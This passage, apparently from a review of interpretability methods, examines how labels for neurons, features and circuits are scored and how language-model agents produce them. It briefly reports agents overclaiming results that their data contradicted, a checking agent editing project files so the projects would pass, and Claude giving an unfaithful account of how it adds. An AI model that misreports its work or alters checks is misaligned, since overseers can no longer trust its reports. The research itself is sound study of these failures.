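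Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these top-scoring labels on new sentences. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the label. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 score 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Another, with a label about four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

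The labels did contain information, since randomly assigned ones had an F1 score of 0. The recall figure may slightly understate their quality, because the group counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had written its labels to explain the strongest activations. But among these 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

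They explain the mismatch with an example much like the subtraction neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If a fraction p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, that chance is about 0.5%, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score even though the neuron is inactive on half of what the label covers.

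Huang and colleagues then used interchange interventions to test whether the labelled neurons affect the model's behaviour. Each task depended on a concept, such as numbers for converting miles to kilometres or locations for naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how strongly GPT-4's labels linked them to the concept, and swapped the activity of the top-ranked neurons between two prompts. For most tasks, this changed the answer as predicted no more often than swapping randomly chosen neurons, though the labels for numbers did somewhat better.

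They never found a neuron that could change the answer alone, which is unsurprising when many neurons contribute to a shared total. Stronger evidence against the labels came from neurons they selected by measuring which ones fire on the concept's words but not on others. Swapping those had far more effect than swapping neurons chosen by label, so effective neurons existed and selecting by label missed them.

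Many labels were also too vague to test properly. Over 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". It is also unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts anything about question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language. The heuristics in Llama 3 are easier to check because a description like "the answer lies between 150 and 180" is exact enough for a program to test.

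### Scores that miss a label that is too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring labels for neurons in vision and language models. They started with the correct label for a neuron and spoiled it in one of two ways. To make it too broad, they doubled the number of inputs it covered by adding random ones. To make it too narrow, they removed a random half of the inputs it covered. A useful score should fall in both cases. These are the percentages of neurons for which it did:

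| Score | Label too broad | Label too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 98.7% |
| Precision | 99.8% | 45.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 53.7% | 98.7% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 60.3% | 87.8% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| F1 | 99.8% | 93.7% |

A common check asks people whether a neuron's top examples fit its label, but this measures only recall. For the invented neuron, people would confirm "subtraction" every time. The fourth row shows the kind of sampling used to test GPT-4's labels. Half of the test inputs are top examples, so the score behaves much like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues say this sampling explains the low F1 scores that Huang's group found.

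Balanced accuracy is the average of a label's success rates on inputs that excite the neuron and on inputs that don't. It is misleading for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose one text in 10,000 is a subtraction. The label "subtraction" then correctly classifies every text that excites the neuron and more than 99.9% of the texts that don't, because nearly all of those aren't subtractions. Its balanced accuracy is almost perfect, although its precision is still 5.2%.

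This weakness matters because current work relies on similar scores. Researchers now mostly label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a layer's activity using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual tests. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict which of several texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some words marked and checks whether the marked words fit the label. The texts that don't activate the feature are normally chosen at random.

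Labellers sometimes also see examples on which the feature is inactive. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), GPT-4o received ten top examples and fifteen inactive ones, and had to write a label of fewer than 20 words. Inactive examples would help with the invented neuron only if some of them were subtractions.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter design. It uses examples from separate articles to write and test the labels, and has one language model write them and another test them. Some of the inactive test texts activate a similar feature. If these were subtractions with results outside the range that activates the neuron, the label "subtraction" would do no better than guessing at telling them from the active texts.

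Kim and colleagues instead compare labels from three language models and treat agreement as a sign of reliability, though they acknowledge that the models may share biases. Agreement would not show that the subtraction label is correct, because three models given only inputs that activate the neuron could all make the same mistake.

### How far a single score can be trusted

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much a label's score depends on arbitrary choices in the test. They scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and calculated what share of the variation reflects lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that the same features score well each time, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is mostly noise:

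| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rephrasing a label changed its score little, which suggests that the scores depend on the label's meaning. Drawing new examples from the same texts changed the ranking of features almost completely. The ten that scored best on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as chance would predict. Averages over many features were much steadier, so they hide how unstable the individual scores are. A high simulation score from one set of examples is very weak evidence that an individual label is accurate.

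Even a steady average score can mislead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that, in many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for trained transformers. These labels may correctly describe which words a feature responds to, but their scores are not evidence of what the network learned to compute, so they can't support a label such as "carries the one", which describes a learned computation.

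### Simulators that already know the answer

Simulation can also test explanations of a whole network, by asking a language model to predict the network's outputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* for networks that classify texts, for example by whether a film review is positive or which profession a biography describes. The language model received a description of the task and, depending on the test, some of the network's earlier answers and an explanation of how the network reaches them. It then predicted the network's answers to new texts.

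The explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the four simulators and did not improve the fourth's. Even with only the task and the class names, simulators scored above 70% on several sets of texts. On IMDB film reviews, their predictions matched the correct answer nearly 100% of the time, whatever else was in the prompt. The simulators seem mostly to have done the task themselves instead of working out what the network would do.

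In one test, the network had to distinguish dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation associated dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against "dentist". The two methods that produced these explanations got the same average score, 71.2%.

Hiding class names stops simulators from answering directly, but it creates another shortcut. When the classes were renamed "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on, the best-scoring explanation revealed the original name of each class but contained no information about how the network decides.

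Poché and colleagues caution that their results "do not establish that explanations are unused". Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no written reasoning, so a stronger model might follow an explanation more closely, though it would also be better at the task itself.

The study didn't cover arithmetic, but the same shortcut should be even easier there. Suppose someone labels Llama 3 8B's method "column addition with carrying" and asks a simulator to predict the model's answers. The simulator can add, so it correctly predicts that Llama will answer 578 for 347 + 231. Llama got 97% of additions right in the bag-of-heuristics study, so the label would score about 97% on those sums. A simulator that ignored its instructions and just added would give the same score to "rotates points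 on a circle", or to no label. Each label would get credit for the simulator's ability to add, whether a person, an agent that runs experiments or a model trained to put activations into words wrote it.

As one remedy, Poché and colleagues recommend using more of the cases that the network gets wrong. The network's answer was wrong in half of their test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score only 50%. For arithmetic, a label would then have to help predict which sums the network gets wrong and how. The label "addition" would not help, because it predicts no errors. The one-digit lookahead rule for carrying would help to some extent, because it predicts trouble with 147 + 255 but not with 147 + 293.

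Labels for single neurons are less exposed to this shortcut, because a simulator has no ready-made answer for how active a neuron will be. But the test material can reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests of GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public site for such labels. The software had marked an average of 3.6 words in texts that didn't activate the feature, compared with 1.9 in texts that did. A rule that used only the number of marks, and was given how many the inactive texts carried, had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

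Those models weren't necessarily counting marks. When Chen removed the clue, the score of the one original scorer that could be rerun hardly changed. In another test, on text without such clues to where the feature fires, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when it had the right label and 0.013 when it had another feature's label. So a simulator can use a neuron label. Swapping in the wrong label is an easy check that would also work for "column addition". If the score stays at 97% with "subtraction" in its place, the simulator isn't using the label.

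A correct label can also score low because the simulator is bad at arithmetic. To apply the label "result between 150 and 180" to "950 − 785", the simulator has to work out that the answer is 165. A simulator that subtracts badly would predict the wrong activations. For rules this exact, a short program can predict the activations instead.

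## Circuit labels written by language-model agents

GPT-4 labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons from excerpts that researchers had already selected. A language-model agent can choose its own evidence by writing prompts and patching activations, then revise its label after reading the results. It could run the test that shows a label like "subtraction" is too broad. It could also skip that test because it recognises the task and has already produced the name of a familiar algorithm. This tendency to stay close to the first answer is called anchoring.

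### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known test case for these agents is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Given "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues propose that the model works in three steps:

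1. Find all the names (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Groups of attention heads carry out the steps. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") move this information to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the name-mover heads' attention to John. The name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. The circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87% of the gap between the two names' logits when all other heads were ablated.

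Wang and colleagues also looked for failures in their own account by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two did behave alike when the group removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when the group searched for the most damaging sets, it found some that made the two differ by as much as 87% of the original gap, so the circuit leaves out heads that the model can use.

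The three steps also make a prediction about passages in which both names occur twice, such as "John and Mary reached the shop. Mary was in a good mood. John handed some milk to". Step 2 then removes both names. A rival rule, "pick the name that isn't the last giver", still gives Mary:

| Passage | Remove repeated names | Not the last giver | GPT-2 small prefers Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Mary | Mary | 99.3% |
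| Extra mention of John | Mary | Mary | 99.6% |
| Extra mention of Mary | no name left | Mary | 76.6% |

The published algorithm correctly predicts that the model has trouble with the third kind of passage, which is good evidence for it. But the model still gets about three-quarters of these passages right, and the algorithm doesn't explain how. Wang and colleagues say they do not fully understand what happens in these cases.

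### An agent that labels published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce labels like "name mover". The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts for a task and one component of a circuit that researchers had already located. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and chose experiments to compare them. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and convert a component's output into logits (the logit lens). After an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls, it wrote a description of the component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions.

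The group used six published circuits with between 8 and 64 components. Two were IOI circuits, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The others completed acronyms, chose a year later than a given one, named the colour of an object, and tracked which object was in which box. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the agent's description of each component by matching it to the closest of the published roles for that circuit. The description counted as correct if this was the role the researchers had assigned to the component.

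The agent did fairly well on this measure, though it rarely matched the published labels perfectly. A simpler system, which gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it write a label in a single pass, did about as well. So either the freedom to design experiments adds little, or the score doesn't measure what it adds.

The score may be unreliable because the circuit for choosing a later year has only two published roles. Its four MLPs compute the comparison, and its eight attention heads identify the starting year. An agent could get full marks by giving the same description to all four MLPs and another to all eight heads.

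The judge's task also hides differences in mechanism. In one run on head 9 of layer 9, a name-mover head in GPT-2 small, the agent concluded that it had found a "human recipient identification" mechanism that works "specifically in social interaction contexts". It added that the head encodes structural information rather than a name's identity. But Wang's group had found that name-mover heads copy whatever name they attend to. A judge that has to pick the closest of six published roles would probably still choose "name mover".

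### Recall and informed guessing

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it tools. Claude cited the original paper and listed the heads by number. It named all three name-mover heads and all four S-inhibition heads correctly but added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token group. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced much of the circuit from memory, but credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

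Nothing in the agent's ordinary output would have revealed this. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the paper's vocabulary, although one from the simpler system used the phrase "name mover". Claude also made mistakes about a circuit that it could recite, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out recall.

For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said every time that it did not know the published findings. It then said that such a circuit would have to bind each object to its box, recognise which box the question is about, look back to where that box was mentioned, and copy the object. This broadly matches what the researchers had found. Claude guessed that the heads that retrieve the object would be in layers 8 to 11. The published ones are in layers 14 to 29, but the judge scores only descriptions of function.

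An agent can make a good guess of this kind by thinking about the task, without any evidence about the network. Similarly, a person who has never examined Llama 3 might say that it adds by carrying. The guess happened to be close for box tracking, but on arithmetic the network's method may differ from the obvious one.

### What scrambled evidence can and cannot show

To find out whether Claude used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the IOI task. Each tool returned a mixture:

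(1 − α) × true result + α × scrambled result

Claude received the true results at α = 0 and only a random rearrangement of them at α = 1. The accuracy of its labels barely changed up to α = 0.7 and fell substantially above that. If Claude had labeled the circuit from memory instead of using the experiments, accuracy should have stayed high throughout.

The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret because the steady scores could come from memory or from good analysis of noisy data. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the recipient's name in each of ten prompts. At α = 0.7, that name still gets 27% in every prompt, while a 63% peak lands on a different random word each time. A careful reader of all ten results could find the real pattern without relying on memory. Haklay and colleagues leave both explanations open.

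The drop in accuracy after scrambling doesn't rule out anchoring either. Claude could look at the evidence, recognise a head as the name mover it remembers, and write that label without considering others. Scrambling would prevent this too, because it removes the clues Claude needs to recognise the head. The accuracy score can't distinguish the two explanations, since the remembered label and the "correct" label are the same.

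Scrambled results also don't favour any rival label. Anchoring matters most when clear evidence supports one label and a familiar name suggests another. One could create that conflict by showing Claude the true results for an S-inhibition head but giving the head the number of a name-mover head. If Claude wrote "copies the recipient's name", the number would have influenced its label more than the results did.

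### Published labels that fit poorly

Some of the agent's apparent errors were weaknesses in the human labels. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which studied IOI in Pythia-160M, labels head 6 of layer 2 a "previous-token head", meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of texts, and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

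That is probably far more often than chance, and the original label described the head's role in IOI sentences, where it could still be accurate. But the name sounds as if it describes what the head does everywhere. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that others had already explained in different models, for clues about what to expect in Pythia. They then used patching to confirm that the expected types of head were present. This is efficient, but it can lead people to anchor on the names they bring with them.

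The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its published account labels 40 heads in LLaMA-7B "value fetchers", meaning that they find the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues ran each head on 500 prompts. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object in more than half of the prompts, and the rates ranged from 2% to 90%. For one head, the logit lens gave a wrong object from the prompt as the top token 66% of the time. An agent that described such a head accurately would have lost a point for disagreeing with the published label.

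### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they first swapped the weights that determine where a head looks (its KQ circuit), then separately those that determine what it writes (its OV circuit). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

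d(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the probabilities of the next token. A silhouette score then compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the groups are compact and well separated. These are the averages, alongside those for random groups:

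| Circuit | Random | Published | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Every grouping beat the random one, and the published grouping usually scored highest. In three circuits, the agent's best run scored higher than the published grouping, although choosing the best of fifteen runs favors the agent. Groupings with higher swap scores tended to agree more with the published ones, except in Pythia-160M.

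The swap test measures only how a labeller groups the heads. If an agent put the three name-mover heads together and called them "carry detectors", the score would be the same. An agent could also do well by reproducing the published IOI groups from memory, since it would then get their score of 0.21. The test could help researchers choose between several runs of an agent, as Haklay and colleagues suggest, but the labels would still need to be tested separately.

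### Circuits with known programs

For most of their study, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers instead of published circuits, leaving agents much less to remember. Each transformer was made by converting a written program into a network, then retraining it so that interventions on each part had the effects expected from the program. The program therefore provides the correct label for each of the 163 components. Most networks trained in the ordinary way have no such reference, since several explanations may fit the same network.

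One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. In the network, an MLP marks each token as "x" or not, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

The agent, called HyVE, sees five examples of inputs and outputs but no name or description of the task. It examines one component at a time in a loop:

1. Observe the component's activity, using code that the agent writes.
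2. Propose a hypothesis about its role.
3. Plan and run a causal test, such as ablation or patching.
4. Accept the hypothesis, or reject it and return to step 2.

For the MLP in the example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the output for "x" differed sharply from that for other tokens. It proposed that the MLP detects "x". It then patched in the activity from a different token, and the result changed almost exactly as predicted. HyVE can test up to three hypotheses per component. If none passes, it keeps the last as a tentative label.

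At the end, HyVE assigns each component to one of five broad categories, describes its role in words, and states what the whole network does. Two language models judged the descriptions, and the lower of their scores counted. Khan and colleagues also ran the system without the causal tests:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
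| Category, no validation | 70% | 73% | 69% | 68% |
| Role in words | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Role in words, no validation | 45% | 51% | 53% | 24% |
| Whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Whole task, no validation | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores look better than they are. One category covers 72 of the 120 MLPs, and another covers 32 of the 43 attention heads. Assigning the first to every MLP and the second to every head would be right 64% of the time without any experiments, so Qwen's 67% is barely better than this baseline and Claude's 79% is moderately better.

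Validation helped Claude and Gemini most. GPT-5.4 gained little from it, and half of its code failed to run, although human raters thought it planned the best tests. Even Claude and Gemini achieved most of their scores without validation. Many labels were evidently correct at the first guess, and a reader who saw only the final labels could not tell which had passed a test.

The agents found it harder to write correct descriptions than to choose correct categories. One agent recognised that the attention head in the "x" example calculates a running fraction, but wrote that it attends preferentially to the "x" positions. The head actually attends to all positions equally, and the mechanism the agent described would compute a different function. For example, if "x" received twice the attention of other tokens, the output after c, x, a would be 1/2 instead of 1/3.

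### An unrestricted coding agent

Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had the same information, but Claude Code could use any method. It ran a causal test in only 15 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the model.

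It still identified the task as often as HyVE, at 76.7%. An agent can evidently identify the task from inputs and outputs alone, much as simulators predicted a network's answers by doing the task themselves. HyVE also instructs its agent to trust the examples over any mechanisms it has found that conflict with them. The whole-task score is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that interpretability agents can rely solely on behavioural evaluation.

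Claude Code did worse than HyVE at categorising the components and describing their roles. A correct statement such as "this network calculates the fraction of x" can therefore come with untested component labels.

### Three-number addition in Llama 3 8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a real circuit, which Llama 3 8B uses for sums of three numbers, written "A+B+C=". Other researchers had located the circuit in 2025, after the training data of the three agents ended. Khan's group selected ten components and worked out reference labels with 99 sums that Llama answered correctly. Three people then rated the agents' descriptions:

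| Agent | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Some components are straightforward. One head in layer 16 attends to the first number in all 99 sums and carries it to the end of the prompt. Preventing it from attending to that number cut accuracy from 100% to 10%. Validation improved the label for another head in layer 16, which attends to the third number. Claude first proposed that this head was the main route for that number, but ablating it made no difference. Claude then proposed that it was a backup, and found that it became important once two stronger heads were removed. In the reference experiments, removing those two cut accuracy to 41%, and removing the backup as well cut it to 12%.

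The main error, especially for Gemini, was to treat signals that correlate with the answer as its cause. The three late MLPs show why this is tempting:

| MLP | Correct answer in its top five, by logit lens | Llama's accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 5% | 74% |
| Layer 29 | 39% | 100% |
| Layer 31 | 57% | 99% |

Llama adds almost as well without the layer 31 MLP, even though the logit lens makes that layer look most like the place where the answer is produced. The layer also raises the logits of the three original numbers and their partial sums nearly as much as the answer's. Removing the layer 20 MLP causes a quarter of the sums to fail, but the logit lens shows it promoting no recognisable answer. An agent that relied on the logit lens would rank these MLPs almost in reverse order of importance.

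The reference label for layers 29 and 31, "redundant", may itself be too strong. Removing one member of a heuristic ensemble often doesn't change the answer. Patching layer 29 with its activity from a different sum raised the logit of that sum's answer by about 1.3, though never enough to change the output. A component that adds a little weight to the right answer would behave this way. Gemini had too little evidence to call such components causes, but the reference experiments don't show that they contribute nothing.

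None of the ten reference labels describes how Llama adds. Five concern heads that move numbers to the end of the prompt, and the label for layer 20 is "latent arithmetic feature builder". An agent could therefore get all ten right without deciding whether Llama uses column addition, waves or a bag of heuristics.

More recent agents also had trouble moving from correlation to cause on a different task. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten agents search 131,072 sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent at finding features that are active on the right texts, Kimi K3, scored 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. The best agent at finding features that make the model write about the concept when amplified, Grok 4.6, scored only 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts'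 features. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the agents could only measure activations while searching, not amplify features, and some of the experts' features came from a public list of features already known to work when amplified. But Tan and colleagues found that the agents often misread the measurements they did have.

### A conclusion that contradicts its own result

Agents now also plan and carry out whole studies. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system built on Claude Opus 4.7 that proposes hypotheses and tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. When an agent also writes the report, readers may see only its account of the findings.

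In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Code to check 30 interpretability projects by running their code. Ten were replications of published work by agents, ten were investigations of open questions by agents, and ten were written by humans. The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they had missed. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, which includes whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

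One replication concerned IOI. The agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the published hypothesis, but the circuit it had isolated retained −4.2% of the model's performance, compared with 87% for the original circuit. The negative value means that, on average, the agent's circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher score than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.

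This looks like anchoring, but there are two other possible explanations. The replication instructions included the hypothesis, so the agent didn't need to remember it. Agents may also be inclined to report success. In one of the open-ended projects, which had no known answer to recall, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit even though removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass.

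### Measuring anchoring directly

A literature search found no study that measures anchoring on algorithm names, for instance by renaming a task or by comparing agents that see its description with agents that don't. Khan and colleagues hid the task description and left out IOI to prevent recall, but did not run a comparison with the description included. Haklay and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence but not the task.

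The experiment would be fairly simple with networks that have known programs. One could build a network that compares numbers with the invented ensemble of four digit rules, and give it to several groups of agents. All would have the same tools and the same examples, with numbers up to 999. Only the name of the task would differ:

- "digit-by-digit comparison", which is wrong but plausible
- "weighted digit rules", which is right
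- "G0034", the kind of empty name that McDermott recommended

Each agent would write its label and then predict the network's answers to held-out inputs without running the network. Given 2,100 and 1,900, an agent that believes the network uses the school method would predict 2,100, but the network picks 1,900. If 40% of agents made this mistake after seeing the wrong name and 5% after seeing "G0034", the wrong name would account for 35 percentage points of the error rate. Researchers should also record how many agents in each group tried a four-digit number before choosing a label, since anchoring might work by discouraging agents from running this decisive test.

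The group with the right name is necessary because a task's name is usually good evidence about the task, so paying attention to it isn't a mistake in itself. Anchoring is a fault when an agent keeps a wrong name that it could easily have refuted with its tools.

Recall needs a separate test, and IOI would suit it well. A transformer adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so their order makes no difference. One could shuffle the heads within each layer of GPT-2 small, which would renumber most of them without changing any of the model's outputs. The agent's experiments would still return true results. An agent that labels heads by their remembered numbers would now get many wrong, while one that labels them by their behaviour would do as well as before. Catching an agent that recognises the circuit from its behaviour would also require changing the network so that a familiar-looking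 head does something new.

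## Models that put computations into words

An agent that labels a circuit has to run experiments and interpret the results. It would be quicker to ask the model how it got its answer, or to train a second model to describe the first one's activations. In both cases a language model writes the label, and its training text includes many explanations of textbook methods, such as carrying the one in addition.

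### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024, completes "36+59=". It found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum. In this pathway, a feature for "add something near 57" feeds one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds "the sum is near 92". The other pathway determines the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds "the sum ends in 5".

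The two pathways determine the answer only in combination. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, at 3 away, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. In this account, the model doesn't carry a 1 from the units to the tens. It doesn't need to, because its size estimate comes from the whole numbers and so already includes what the units contribute.

To label the features, the group plotted each one's activity at the "=" sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The feature for 6 and 9 responds when the two numbers end in those digits, in either order, as they do in 200 of the sums. It also fires in texts that contain no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it fires where the next token is the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature also fires in a table of astronomical measurements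 in which a period starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes.

These examples are good evidence that the label describes more than a reaction to the prompt format. But the researchers found them by looking at texts that activate the feature, and that method can't detect when a label is too broad.

When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 in the citation example with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the feature sets the last digit. But it isn't evidence against carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1, so column addition would also give 1998. Substituting a feature for 1 and 4 would be more informative. Those digits also add up to 5 but carry nothing, so column addition would give 1985, whereas a model that estimates the size of the sum separately should still output 1995.

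### What an attribution graph leaves out

The pathways come from an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues build one as follows:

1. They train a second network, with 30 million features like those of a sparse autoencoder, to imitate the output of the model's MLPs.
2. They run the prompt, copy the attention patterns from the real model, and add an "error node" wherever the imitation differs from the original.
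3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weak connections.
4. They group similar features by hand and name the groups.
5. They suppress or swap some of the groups in the real model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The error nodes have no interpretation, so part of the computation stays unlabelled. The graph also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it can't show why a head attends where it does. For example, when Claude completes a sentence about the opposite of "small", the features for opposites seem to work mainly by changing where heads attend, and the graph leaves out that step.

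Some of the checks in step 5 are also weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer during an intervention, so certain effects in the earlier layers automatically agree with the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. They estimate that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are the successful ones.

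### Heuristic ensemble, lookup table or algorithm?

The term "lookup table" fits the step of Claude's addition that involves the feature for 6 and 9, but not the addition as a whole. In that step, the model seems to have memorised which last digit results from each pair of last digits, as many people have. That takes only 55 entries if order doesn't matter, compared with 10,000 for a table of whole sums.

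Whether to call the procedure an algorithm or a pair of heuristics depends on how accurate the rough estimate is. If the last digit is always right and the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number with that last digit lies within 5 of the estimate, and it is the correct answer. The procedure would then never fail, so it would count as an algorithm, though not the one taught in school. If the estimate is sometimes off by more than 5, the two pathways are heuristics that usually produce the right answer together. A graph of one sum doesn't show how large the error gets on other sums. Lindsey and colleagues call the pathways heuristics, which is the safer name until someone measures the estimate's error over the whole range.

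The long and short waves in GPT-2-XL had the same two roles as the pathways Anthropic found, so those pathways are less likely to be an artifact of its method.

### Claude's own explanation

The group then asked Claude to answer 36 + 59 in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it had worked that out. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers also traced how Claude produced the 95 in this conversation, and found the same features as before.

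The explanation is partly accurate, since the model does treat 6 and 9 as a pair with a known result, but no evidence supports the carry. A carry could still be hidden in an error node, so the evidence that Claude uses the two pathways is stronger than the evidence that it uses nothing else.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between how a model adds and how it says it adds comes from training. The model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learns to add through a different process, so its explanation may not describe the method it used.

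Claude's answers would rarely show whether the explanation is true, because column addition and the two pathways usually give the same result. Even a wrong answer might not distinguish the two methods. A person who forgets the carry gets 85, and so does a model whose rough estimate is 88 instead of 92, because 85 is then the nearest number that ends in 5.

Anthropic has since described a set of representations in Claude, the "J-space", that the model can use flexibly. For example, when "France" is active there, Claude can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. But most of what Claude does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. If quick addition also happens outside it, Claude may be able to report little about how it adds, though this is only a guess.

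### Activation oracles

A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, so it doesn't rely on that model's account of itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers that answer questions. A user runs the target model on some text, saves activations from one layer, and gives them to the verbaliser with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

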